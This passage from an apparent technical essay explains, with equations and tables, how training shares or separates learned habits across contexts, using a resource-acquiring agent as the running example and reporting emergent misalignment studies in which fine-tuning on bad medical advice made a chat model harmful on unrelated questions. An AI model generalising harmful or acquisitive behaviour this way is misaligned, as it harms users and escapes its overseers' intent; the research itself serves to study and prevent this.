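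τ · dB₁/dt = (√P / M²) · B₂ · B₁ · (S − B₂ · B₁² · D)

τ · dB₂/dt = (P / M²) · B₁² · (S − B₂ · B₁² · D)

S measures how strongly inputs and targets correlate in the data, and D is the variance of the inputs. The bracketed term is the remaining error, which reaches zero when the network has learned the component. Each route makes up 1/M² of the training, and a hidden pathway receives gradient from all P of its routes. These routes connect √P input domains to √P output domains, so the weights of each domain receive gradient from √P routes.

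With ten domains on each side, there are 100 routes. The last column of the table gives the time until the pathway grows rapidly, in units of τ / (S · σ₀). It comes from solving the equations for hidden, input and output weights that all start at the same very small strength σ₀.

| Routes per hidden pathway (P) | Rate factor, hidden weights | Rate factor, input and output weights | Time to rapid growth |
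|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dedicated pathways) | 1/100 | 1/100 | 100 |
| 4 | 4/100 | 2/100 | 39 |
| 25 | 25/100 | 5/100 | 11 |
| 100 (full sharing) | 1 | 1/10 | 4 |

The fully shared pathway has a hidden rate factor 100 times larger than a dedicated one, but it takes off only about 24 times sooner because the input and output weights learn more slowly. Once the shared pathway has learned the mapping, the bracketed term is close to zero, and the dedicated pathways stop growing while still tiny. Saxe and colleagues call this a pathway race with an implicit bias toward shared representations. It gives a mechanism for Redwood Research's remark that widely applicable patterns might win because they get reinforced in more circumstances.

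### Routes the network never trained on

To test for sharing, Saxe and colleagues trained a network on only some of the routes between input and output domains, then measured its performance on the others. There were seven domains on each side, and they trained each input domain with four output domains. The network had to give the properties of four items, and it did so correctly on all 49 routes, including the 21 it had never trained on. An item produced the same hidden activity whichever input domain it came from, so output weights learned with one input domain worked with any other.

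They then varied the proportion of trained routes in a network with ten domains on each side. When each input domain was trained with only a few output domains, the advantage of sharing was small and the error on untrained routes stayed large. The network reliably learned the shared solution once training covered roughly 40% of the routes.

The pattern was the same with real images. The researchers made input domains by rotating images or shuffling their pixels, and output domains by shuffling the labels. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). With 40 transformations each for inputs and outputs there were 1,600 routes, and with 100 there were 10,000. Accuracy on the trained routes was always high, and accuracy on untrained routes matched it once about 40% of the routes were trained. The photographs first went through a frozen network already trained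 on CIFAR-10, which probably made a common representation easier to find.

The 40% figure depends on the setup. When the researchers added a mild non-linearity to the network, the threshold on MNIST fell to about 25%. In a later experiment by other researchers on the same kind of task, a linear network succeeded after training on two of every seven routes (29%).

An untrained route in these tests combines a familiar input domain with a familiar output domain. The charity's office is a harder case because the agent has never trained the input weights for that setting. The theory does not imply that a new kind of input will reach the shared pathway. The agent in the running example also uses each screen only with its own controls. With ten such games, it would train on ten routes out of 100, well below any of these thresholds, and separate habits could persist. An agent built on a language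 model is more likely to share a pathway because it reads every task and writes every action as text, so its tasks use common input and output weights from the start.

### Rich and lazy learning

The race requires small starting weights. When Saxe and colleagues varied the starting scale, every network reached zero error on the routes it trained on, but only those with small starting weights also performed well on untrained routes. In networks with large starting weights, the same item produced unrelated patterns of activity in different domains throughout training. The tests on images gave the same result.

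Researchers call the two outcomes rich and lazy learning. In the rich regime, a network's internal features change to fit the task. In the lazy regime, they stay almost fixed and mainly the readout adapts, because large random weights already provide enough varied features to solve the task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that output scale has a similar effect. Scaling the output down pushes a network towards the rich regime, and scaling it up makes training nearly linear and lazy.

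In the example with two weights per pathway, growth no longer compounds if the starting weights are so large that training changes them by only a small fraction. The shared and local pathways then learn in the ratio of three to one, which gives the same 75% as the single-layer model, where a shared feature was assumed. A lazy network can generalise a habit only as far as its starting features are already general. The random features in Saxe and colleagues' lazy networks were not shared, so nothing carried over.

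*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) uses exact solutions to show that the regime depends on the relative scale of a network's layers as well as the overall scale of its starting weights. Even within the rich regime, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* that a pathway learns faster when its output weight starts out larger than its input weights. They studied a network whose two hidden neurons learn the same task. If one neuron finishes learning before the other gets going, it does the whole task. Otherwise, each does part of it. Both neurons see every example, so the starting weights determine whether this network learns a single copy or redundant copies.

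The timing of a measurement may matter too, because two networks could differ partway through training but not at the end. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) solves a model in which networks form abstract representations during training. In this model, smaller starting weights make the representation more abstract at its peak but don't change its final level of abstraction.

### Step size and optimiser

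The equations above describe training in infinitely small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, studied larger steps in networks with several parallel pathways, any of which can carry a feature. With small steps, the pathway with a slight initial lead ends up carrying the whole feature, as in the earlier theory. But this solution is sharp, meaning that the error rises steeply when the weights move away from it, and gradient descent with step size η cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

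Dividing a feature of strength σ equally among H pathways of L layers multiplies the sharpness, which is L · σ^(2 − 2/L) for a single pathway, by H^(2/L − 1). For two pathways of 20 layers and a feature of strength 1, sharpness falls from 20 to about 11. Any step size above 2/20 = 0.1 makes the single-pathway solution unstable. The weights then oscillate, which transfers part of the feature to the other pathway until the solution is flat enough to be stable. Kim and Lee saw the same behavior in a small non-linear network with three layers.

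They conclude that large steps favour shared representations, by which they mean features spread over several pathways. All of these pathways are active for every input, so they are redundant copies, and reward in one context would still change behaviour in the others. This does not change the result of the race in Turner's argument.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is a more serious complication. Plain gradient descent learns the strongest components of a task first and the others one by one. Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales each update so that all its components have equal size, which lets a network learn them all at once. The rescaling also removes the advantage that shared pathways get from lying on many paths. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) tested this on the routing task with seven input and seven output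 domains, training each input domain with two output domains. With plain gradient descent, the network gave the right answers on the untrained routes. With a simplified form of Muon, it learned the trained routes equally well but failed on the others, in effect memorising each pair.

The same researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to continue sequences that cycle through eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model trained with plain gradient descent did nearly as well on steps of −2, which it had never seen, as on steps of 2, while the model trained with the full Muon optimiser did poorly on steps of −2.

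Developers have used Muon to train large models, including DeepSeek-V4. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with plain gradient descent, because training becomes unstable. The evidence for path counting therefore comes from a method that developers do not use for large models. The evidence against it under Muon comes only from small networks, and the researchers leave open what happens at scale.

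### Ordinary networks with three contexts

Saxe and colleagues set the gates by hand. In most ordinary networks, each neuron applies a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This acts as a gate, but the neuron's own weights determine when it opens. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to find a gated linear network that produces the same output as a given ReLU network at every moment of training on a given task. The gates of the linear network then show how the ReLU network has divided the task among its neurons.

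In a preliminary test, a ReLU network learned to classify four points. The two classes lay at +Δ and −Δ along one axis, so a linear rule could separate them for any Δ above zero. The network could also use a separate pathway for each point. Its learning curve always matched the faster of these two solutions, which was the linear rule for Δ above about 0.82 and the separate pathways for smaller values. A network can therefore memorise even when a general rule would work, if that rule is hard to learn from the data.

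In the main task, the network received an item and one of three contexts and had to list the item's properties. Some properties applied in every context, and the rest in only one. Nothing in the training pushed neurons towards or away from specialising. Jarvis and colleagues found that the network formed four groups of neurons. One group was a common pathway active in all contexts, and each of the other three was active in two of the three contexts, so no neuron was specific to one context. Jarvis and colleagues call this "structured" mixed selectivity because the groups follow a regular pattern.

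A small calculation shows how such pathways can produce a response that is correct in only one context. Suppose the agent should respond in the trading game and nowhere else. The common pathway learns the average over the three contexts, which is 1/3, and the others correct it. (The common pathway also makes a small adjustment for each context, which the table leaves out.)

| Pathway | Trading | Scheduling | Strategy |
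|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Inactive in strategy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Inactive in scheduling | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Inactive in trading | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Output | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The habit appears only in trading, but no part of the network is used only for trading. A pathway suppresses the habit in scheduling and strategy. If researchers ablated the pathway that is inactive in strategy, the habit would weaken in trading, responses in scheduling would become wrong, and responses in strategy would stay the same.

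Jarvis and colleagues prove, partly by simulation, that this arrangement learns fastest. A ReLU neuron in a network with one hidden layer uses the same weights to set its gate and to pass on its signal, which limits the gates it can have. On this task, the useful gates open always, in certain contexts, or for a single example. A pathway learns faster when its inputs correlate more strongly with its targets, and removing inputs, outputs or examples from the common pathway can only weaken that correlation here. The common pathway is therefore the fastest possible and learns first. What remains to be learned differs between contexts, so the next pathways must open in some contexts and not in others. In simulations, pathways that open in two contexts learned faster than those that open in one. When all six were trained together, the single-context pathways stayed inactive.

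The network reused pathways more as the number of contexts grew. With K contexts, it formed one pathway common to all of them and K others, each active in K − 1 contexts, so with five contexts every pathway served at least four. Speed is again the reason, because a pathway that is closed in only one context learns from nearly all the data. The researchers checked this for three, four and five contexts.

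Adding a second hidden layer also increased reuse. All neurons in the first hidden layer stayed active for every example, and only the second layer separated the contexts, again with pathways that served two of the three contexts. The network could have used the extra layer to open gates for particular combinations of item and context, but it did not. Training was less regular, however. In 100 runs, the pathways appeared at varying times, with the common one emerging long before the others, and some runs did not reach the best possible features.

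When a response is correct in every context, as with a heuristic such as acquiring cheap resources, its average over the contexts is the full response, so the common pathway can learn all of it and leave nothing for the others to correct. The theory therefore predicts shared storage for this kind of heuristic, even in a network that sets its own gates. Habits rewarded in only one game are less predictable in a new setting. For example, in the table, a fourth context that opened all four pathways would produce a third of the trading response, while one that left the suppressing pathway closed could produce all of it.

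### From squared error to reward

Both theories assume that the network learns by reducing squared error on known targets, and both use small, regular tasks. The routing task has one correct mapping for every domain, and the ReLU analysis covers a few items in up to five contexts. The gated equations also need someone to specify the gates, although *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) studies linear networks that learn them. The total size of the weights also puts pressure on copies, separately from learning speed.

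Path counting follows from the chain rule and does not depend on squared error. The gradient of a shared weight is the sum of the contributions from all the contexts that use it. The policy gradient replaces the error passed back along each path with R − b times the gradient of the log-probability of the action, and the contributions still add up. A shared acquisition pathway should therefore receive more reinforcement than a local one. The exact equations, the 24-fold head start and the 40% threshold do not carry over to the policy gradient.

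One difference comes from the factor π · (1 − π), which is small when the agent rarely tries a behaviour. If the agent buys half the time in the trading game but occupies mines only 1% of the time in the strategy game, the strategy game contributes about 25 times less gradient for an equal difference in reward. A context in which the agent never tries to acquire anything contributes no paths. Sharing alone can correct this, because strengthening a pathway in trading also makes the agent occupy mines more often, so the strategy game begins to add more gradient.

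Sparse rewards slow the start further. *The RL Perceptron* (2023) develops a solvable theory of policy learning, and one of its examples gives a reward only if the agent makes 12 correct decisions in a row. With two options per decision, an agent guessing at random would succeed about once in 4,096 attempts. But a perceptron has only one layer of weights, so it cannot model competition between pathways that differ in depth or sharing. Existing solvable models cover either reward or this competition, and a combined theory would have to show how long a shared pathway keeps its advantage when the reward signal is rare and noisy.

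The larger uncertainty for language models is whether reinforcement changes their features at all. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a test of the model's code, decides the reward. It hypothesizes that this training is lazy, meaning that the weights stay close to their pretrained values and the network behaves almost like a linear model around those values. If so, the race between shared and local pathways mostly takes place during pretraining, and reinforcement divides credit among the features learned there. The neural race would apply more directly to a game-playing agent that starts from small random weights and learns from reward alone.

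## What separate copies cost in weights

A shared pathway can dominate local ones early in training because it learns faster, but it may not stay dominant. Training also pushes weights to be small, even after the network has learned its tasks. If one general circuit and nine local ones produce the same behaviour, continued training tends to shift the network toward whichever arrangement needs less weight.

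### Why training keeps weights small

Developers commonly add a penalty called weight decay to the quantity that training minimises:

total = error on the task + (λ/2) · (sum of squared weights)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step the penalty shrinks every weight by a small fraction, so a weight keeps its size only if the task gradient keeps restoring it.

A pathway with input weight u and output weight v adds u · v to the agent's score. If it has to add b, the sum of its squared weights is smallest when both weights are √b, which gives a sum of 2b. For example, weights of 1 and 4 add 4 to the score and their squares sum to 17, while weights of 2 and 2 add the same amount with squares that sum to 8. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, state the general rule that in any network that minimises the total above,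 the input and output weights of each ReLU neuron have equal norms.

Gradient descent favours small weights even without the penalty, because it usually starts near zero and enlarges a weight only as much as needed to reduce the error. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) gives two mathematical reasons for using the penalty as a stand-in for gradient descent. In simple two-layer networks with one output and tiny starting weights, gradient descent and the penalty lead to the same solution. With cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, gradient descent on ReLU networks converges to a point that meets the standard conditions for the smallest weights that still separate right answers from wrong ones by a fixed margin. Lippl and Lindsey call the substitution a heuristic, and the first result fails for deeper networks.

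### One feature or nine copies

Suppose K contexts each have their own readout, as K games with separate controls would, and the heuristic needs strength b in each. One hidden feature with input weight u can serve them all through K output weights of size b/u. Its cost is

u² + K · b²/u²

which is smallest when u² = b√K, and then equals 2b√K. A separate copy for each context costs 2b, or 2bK in total. With nine contexts and b = 1, the shared feature costs 6 and the copies cost 18. Adding a tenth context raises the cost of the shared feature by 0.32, while a tenth copy costs another 2.

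Summed over all features d, the penalty is

2 · Σ_d √(β_d1² + β_d2² + … + β_dK²)

where β_dk is the strength of feature d in context k. Statisticians call this form a group lasso. Lippl and Lindsey use it for two tasks, and Shenouda and colleagues show that it holds for any number of outputs.

The size of the saving depends on which parts of the pathway the contexts share.

| Arrangement | Cost | With K = 9, b = 1 |
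|---|---|---|
| One feature and one readout for all contexts | 2b | 2 |
| One feature, a separate readout for each context | 2b√K | 6 |
| Two redundant copies at half strength, each with separate readouts | 2b√K | 6 |
| A separate copy for each context | 2bK | 18 |

The fully shared circuit has the smallest sum of squared weights, the quantity that weight decay penalizes, and it would also best support Turner's conclusion. In a two-layer network, redundant copies of a feature do not increase this sum, so weight decay does not remove them. In longer pathways they do increase it. For example, splitting a three-layer pathway into two equal halves raises the sum by 26%.

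The saving disappears if the contexts have no inputs or outputs in common. A neuron that reads nine separate cues and drives nine separate controls needs nine weights on each side, and its squared weights sum to 18, the same as for nine copies. A third layer of weights restores part of the saving because the contexts can share the middle weight. The sum is then about 13 with sharing and 27 with copies. An agent whose games each have their own screen and controls can therefore save weight only in its middle layers, while a language model can save it throughout.

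The penalty can also make a network share neurons between unrelated tasks. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) analyses networks that take one number as input and give one output per task. Each neuron adds a bend to the output curves at some input value. With one task, many different networks can fit the data with the smallest possible weights. With two or more tasks, the solution is almost always unique, and every task's curve runs straight from each data point to the next. Bends need the smallest weights at the data points, where all the tasks can use them, so every neuron contributes to every output.

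The function for one task may still bend upwards where the function for another bends downwards. Researchers who found a neuron active in trading, scheduling and strategy would have to check the sign and size of its effect in each context before concluding that the network had stored one heuristic.

### Reusing a feature that already exists

The penalty also gives the price of extending a feature to a new context. If a feature already has strength a in older contexts, using it at strength m in a new one adds

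2 · (√(a² + m²) − a)

to the cost. The table gives this extra cost for m = 1, together with two sensitivities that Lippl and Lindsey use to describe the penalty. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which the extra cost rises when m rises by 1%, and the feature dependence is the percentage by which it changes when a rises by 1%.

| Existing strength a | Extra cost of strength 1 in a new context | ℓ-order | Feature dependence |
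|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.49 | 1.29 | −0.29 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.71 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 1.95 | −0.95 |

The sensitivities always add up to 1, because doubling both a and m doubles the penalty. Lippl and Lindsey prove this for all the penalties they study, including those for fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained network on a new task). This fixed sum forces a trade-off between reuse and sparsity (relying on few features).

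The ℓ-order determines how sparse the solution is. Suppose a network must produce an output of 1 from two features, one with activity 1 and the other with activity 0.5. If the penalty is proportional to strength (ℓ-order 1), the best solution uses the first feature alone. If the penalty grows with the square of strength (ℓ-order 2), the best solution uses both, at strengths 0.8 and 0.4. The network therefore adds few new features, because their penalty is large. It uses many strong existing features at once, because strengthening them adds little penalty. An agent with a strong general concept of cheap resources would probably reuse it, but it would also reuse any other strong feature that was active when it earned the reward.

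Between these extremes, the fine-tuning penalty favours a small subset of the features that pretraining has built. Lippl and Lindsey call this nested feature selection. They pretrained simple linear networks on a task with 40 relevant features, then trained them on a task that used only some of those features. The networks needed fewer examples for a smaller subset only if Lippl and Lindsey shrank all the weights after pretraining. Small ReLU networks showed the same benefit without this step, but not when they learned both tasks together.

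The same researchers then pretrained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on 98 of the 100 categories in a photograph collection and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. Shrinking the weights before fine-tuning improved its accuracy and left its internal activity with fewer dimensions, nearly all of them inherited from pretraining. A Vision Transformer, an image network with the same kind of architecture as a language model, showed signs of nested selection without any shrinking.

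The case is harder when two features are similar but not identical, as the best detectors for cheap goods and for idle processors might be. Lippl and Lindsey found that joint training stores two such features in separate neurons, while fine-tuning can turn an existing feature towards the new direction. When the features had a cosine similarity of 0.9, fine-tuned networks did better than networks that had learned only the new task, whereas joint training helped only when examples were scarce. An agent that learns its jobs one after another could therefore end up with more sharing than one that learns them together.

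Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, extended the theory to a wide range of starting weights. The two sensitivities then add up to between 1 and 2, so reuse and sparsity cannot both be at their maximum, but a network can lose both. If the weights start out very large, or the readout weights are very large when fine-tuning begins, the network learns the new task as if pretraining had given it nothing to reuse. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers led to a middle regime with some reuse and some sparsity, and they improved fine-tuning in ResNets as well.

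### Why a general rule can start out more expensive

The comparison so far assumed that the general feature takes no more to build than a local one. But a general rule may need extra computation, in which case it is better only with enough data or contexts.

Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). In grokking, a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples while failing on new ones, and much later begins to answer the new ones correctly too. They proposed that the network contains two competing circuits, one that memorises the examples and one that computes the general rule. The memorising circuit learns quickly, but the general one is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Once both exist, weight decay gradually shifts strength from the memorising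 circuit to the general one.

Memorising requires larger weights with each new example, while a general rule already covers new examples. Below some critical amount of data, memorising requires smaller weights than the rule. Varma and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They gave some networks random answers, which the networks could only memorise. The weight norm needed for a given level of confidence rose with the number of examples in these networks and stayed flat in networks that had learned the rule.

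They then predicted that a network could lose a general rule, and confirmed it. They took networks that had learned the rule from all the data and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining examples fell to near zero. The size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted. Near that size the two circuits should be evenly matched, and at least 6 of 200 runs there settled at middling accuracy.

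The same trade-off applies to contexts. Suppose a general cheapness detector needs extra machinery that adds 5 to the sum of squared weights, on top of the 2√K for a feature of strength 1 shared across K contexts. With four contexts, the general detector totals 9 and separate copies total 8. With five, the totals are about 9.5 and 10. By analogy with the addition networks, an agent that learned a general rule in many contexts might replace it with local ones if engineers continued training it in only two.

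Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though more slowly, so weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent's tendency toward small weights plays the same role. They also note that their tasks have one memorising solution and one general solution with nothing in between, whereas a language model has many circuits that differ in efficiency and learning speed.

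### How many tasks a general rule needs

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured a similar crossover in the number of tasks. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. A transformer saw up to 16 noisy examples of inputs and outputs computed from that list and had to predict the next output. The training lists came from a fixed pool, so the network could memorise the pool and work out which list was in use, or it could learn ridge regression, which works for any list.

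The transformer memorised when trained on a small pool of tasks, and it did badly on new lists. It learned the general method when the pool was large enough, although memorising would have given a lower training error. The threshold for the main model was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training examples per task made the model memorise more closely below that threshold and made it more general above it.

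Raventós and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, as expected if the weight penalty favors a general rule over separate copies, although it made the models less accurate. A smaller model switched at between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or width raised its threshold. A larger network has more room for copies, so it needs more task variety before it switches to a general rule.

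Later work has disputed whether the general method lasts. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, modelled the choice as a balance between accuracy and complexity:

log odds of memorising = γ · N^(1−α) · (accuracy advantage of memorising) − (extra complexity of memorising)

N is the number of training steps, γ and α are constants fitted to the data, and complexity is measured by compressed program length raised to a third fitted power. Early in training the complexity term dominates, which favours the general method. The accuracy term grows with N, so memorising can take over later. The time until that happens grows faster than the number of tasks. With three fitted constants, the formula closely matched the behaviour of transformers on regression and two other kinds of task. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising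 even with very many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues had reported movement only towards the general method. Wider networks memorised more in their experiments too.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous one, according to one of K sets of probabilities. They found two thresholds in K, with different causes. Below the first, the network memorised the sets. Above it, a circuit that works for any set developed first, which they attribute to a race between circuits, the same mechanism that favours shared pathways. Between the two thresholds, the general circuit was temporary and the network eventually memorised the sets. Above the second, the network stayed general, apparently because it could not store all the sets reliably.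 A threshold between memorising and generalising therefore has at least three possible causes: the size of the weights required, learning speed and limited capacity. Weight decay's effect on the threshold is evidence for only the first.

The variety of tasks matters as well as their number. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives mathematically the shift from memorising to generalising, and in its model, inputs with more dimensions require more tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) uses an angle to measure the range of directions the training tasks cover. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow range handled new tasks inside that range but failed on tasks pointing almost the opposite way. They succeeded on those only when the range reached about 120 degrees, whatever the depth of the network. In the running example,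 hundreds of trading games would probably produce a general rule for trading games, but the agent might still not apply it in the charity's office.

### When exceptions make copies cheaper

All these comparisons assume that the heuristic is right in every context. Suppose instead that it earns reward in most of the K contexts, but the agent must suppress it in s of them.

With a separate readout for each context, an exception adds nothing to the weight penalty because the network leaves that readout at zero. If six of nine contexts reward the heuristic, the penalty is 2√6, or about 4.9, for the shared feature and 12 for six copies. The shared feature has the smaller penalty whenever at least two contexts reward the heuristic.

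With one common readout, exceptions require additional weight. The score in context k is again w + w_k, but each part now comes from a two-layer pathway, which requires weight equal to twice the size of its contribution, whether it pushes towards or away from acquiring. The network can use a general rule with w = b and cancel it in each of the s exceptions with a local contribution of −b, which requires 2b(1 + s) in total. Or it can set w to zero and build a copy for each of the K − s rewarded contexts, which requires 2b(K − s). Copies require less weight when s is greater than (K − 1)/2.

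The table gives both costs for nine contexts and b = 1. The last two columns give the shared weight that minimizes the cost and the shared weight in the earlier model with a single layer of fixed features.

| Contexts that need suppression | General rule plus exceptions | Copies | Cheapest shared weight | Shared weight, fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 0.8 |
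| 3 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

With fixed features, the general tendency weakens gradually as exceptions accumulate. Under the weight penalty, it stays at full strength up to three exceptions and vanishes at five. Since only w carries over to a new context, an agent that had to hold back in three of nine contexts would still acquire things at full strength in a tenth context. This is a reason to expect a broad goal with narrow exceptions, the pattern Ngo and colleagues suggested, as long as the exceptions are a minority.

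Networks can also handle exceptions at lower cost. If all the exceptions share a recognisable property, such as a user who has set a spending limit, one suppressing pathway can cover them all, and the total cost is 4 however many there are. The agent would then carry over the condition along with the habit. If the exceptions have nothing in common, one suppressing neuron can detect their s separate cues, which adds 2√s to the cost of the general rule. Alternatively, the network could replace the general rule with one neuron that detects the cues of all the rewarded contexts, at a cost of 2√(K − s). That neuron would do nothing in an unfamiliar context. With nine contexts, this replacement has the lower cost once there are three exceptions. Which option costs least therefore depends on which cues the network can combine.

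### A general and a narrow habit in one language model

Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the two kinds of solution directly in a language model, in work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of questions unrelated to medicine, another case of emergent misalignment. Because every training example was about medicine, the general habit saved no weights by serving several training contexts. Any advantage it had must have come from what the model already contained.

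The researchers found it hard to teach the medical habit alone. When they mixed in good advice on other subjects, the model still became generally harmful even if bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. With less than that, it learned neither the medical habit nor the general one well. They succeeded by penalizing any change in the model's answers outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no harmful answers to the general questions. If the penalty was too weak, the model seemed harmful only in medicine, but scaling up the trained weights brought back the harmful answers to general questions. It had learned the general habit and a way to suppress it, which resembles a general rule with exceptions.

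They trained matching general and narrow versions in three forms, all acting on the same middle layer: a single vector added to the model's internal activity, a very small set of added weights, and a larger set. They then compared the versions in four ways.

- For efficiency, they rescaled each version to many sizes and measured the error on the medical training data. The general version reached a lower error, and its best size was typically smaller.
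- For stability, they mixed random noise into the trained parameters. The error of the narrow version rose faster in all three forms.
- They removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution. It turned back into the general one.
- The general version changed the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow version did. It also moved the model's answers about twice as far from the original, even on medical questions.

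The researchers conclude that the general habit is the easier solution because pretraining left the model with a broad and efficient representation of misalignment. In the reuse table's terms, the existing strength a is high for "harmful" and low for "harmful, but only about medicine". They also got a narrow habit without the penalty by training repeatedly on very few examples. About 4 were enough for the small set of added weights, and 15 to 25 for the larger one. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, but the result fits Varma and colleagues' finding that memorising needs smaller weights when there is little data.

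One reader was surprised that the general version fitted the medical data better, since simplicity alone explains only why a model might prefer it. One of the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to judge whether a question is medical, and that if it sometimes misjudges, it gives the expected bad advice a very low probability, which the training loss penalizes heavily. The reader doubted that a capable model would make this mistake. Someone else replied that slight uncertainty would be enough, for example over whether jaw pain is a medical or a dental problem. Nobody in the exchange had tested this explanation.

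Another reader found the general solution's lower error unsurprising, because only the narrow one had to satisfy an additional penalty. This weakens the comparison of errors but does not explain why the narrow solution reverted when the researchers removed the penalty. A further objection was that GPT-4o had written the data under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. A model can reproduce such data by learning a similarly short instruction, and advice with a more complicated origin might not generalise as broadly.

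In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) question how general the habit is. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of models and datasets. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half.

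They also found that fine-tuning on medical and financial advice produced similar internal directions (cosine 0.77), while fine-tuning on medical advice and insecure code produced unrelated ones (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. This looks like partial overlap, with one representation for several kinds of advice and another for code.

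*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* makes a related criticism by separating levels of generalisation. Soligo replied that the disagreement is about definitions. Her group defines a domain as a subject area, so by that definition a model that moves from recommending the wrong vitamin to giving harmful answers outside medicine has generalised broadly. The distinction matters for Turner's argument because a habit that covers all advice could still be absent from an agent's other work.

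These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement, and the proposed explanation for the general version's lower error depends on the supervised loss. That loss is 6.9 when the model gives the expected answer a probability of 0.001, and 0.05 when the probability is 0.95. Under reinforcement, a model that misses an opportunity loses at most the reward for that attempt. Rare misjudgements about the subject would therefore harm a narrow habit less than under supervised training, although the narrow version would still need more weight.

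## How conflict between contexts pushes circuits apart

When one context punishes a habit that the others reward, a general circuit needs more weight. The conflict also interferes with training, because a weight change that improves the agent in one context can make it worse in another. Researchers who train one network on many tasks call this gradient conflict.

### Opposite changes to one weight

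The gradients of two contexts conflict when their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, is negative.

Suppose the strategy game changes so that undefended mines are usually bait, and an agent that occupies one loses its troops. Two weights in the agent's network feed into the decision to acquire. One reads the feature for cheap resources, and the other reads a feature for low stocks. At some point in training the gradients for these two weights are

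trading: (4, 2)

strategy: (−2, 1)

Suppose the gradients for the weights on cheapness and low stocks are (4, 2) in trading and (−2, 1) in a strategy game. Both contexts would gain from a larger weight on low stocks, but they need opposite changes to the weight on cheapness. The dot product of the gradients is 4 · (−2) + 2 · 1 = −6, and dividing by their lengths gives a cosine of −0.6. Plain training adds the gradients and moves the weights by a small multiple of (2, 3). The effect on each context is roughly proportional to the dot product of this step with the context's own gradient, which is 14 for trading and −1 for the strategy game. Total performance improves, but the agent gets slightly worse at the strategy game.

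Only weights that both contexts use can contribute to the dot product, so separate circuits never conflict. The earlier model with fixed features, one shared weight w and one local weight per context, gives the outcome of a conflict exactly. If context k needs an output of T_k, training ends with

w = (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_K) / (K + 1)

When three contexts all need T, the shared weight reaches 75% of T, as before. When one of the three needs −T instead, the shared weight reaches only 25% of T, and the local weights make up the difference. When there are two contexts, one needing T and the other −T, the shared weight ends at zero and the habit is stored entirely in the local weights.

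### Gradient surgery

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), an algorithm for removing the conflict from each training step.

1. Compute a separate gradient for each task.
2. For each task i, go through the other tasks j in random order and take the dot product of the two gradients.
3. If it is negative, remove the part of task i's gradient that points against task j's, by replacing g_i with g_i − (g_i · g_j / |g_j|²) · g_j.
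4. Add up the adjusted gradients and pass the sum to the optimiser.

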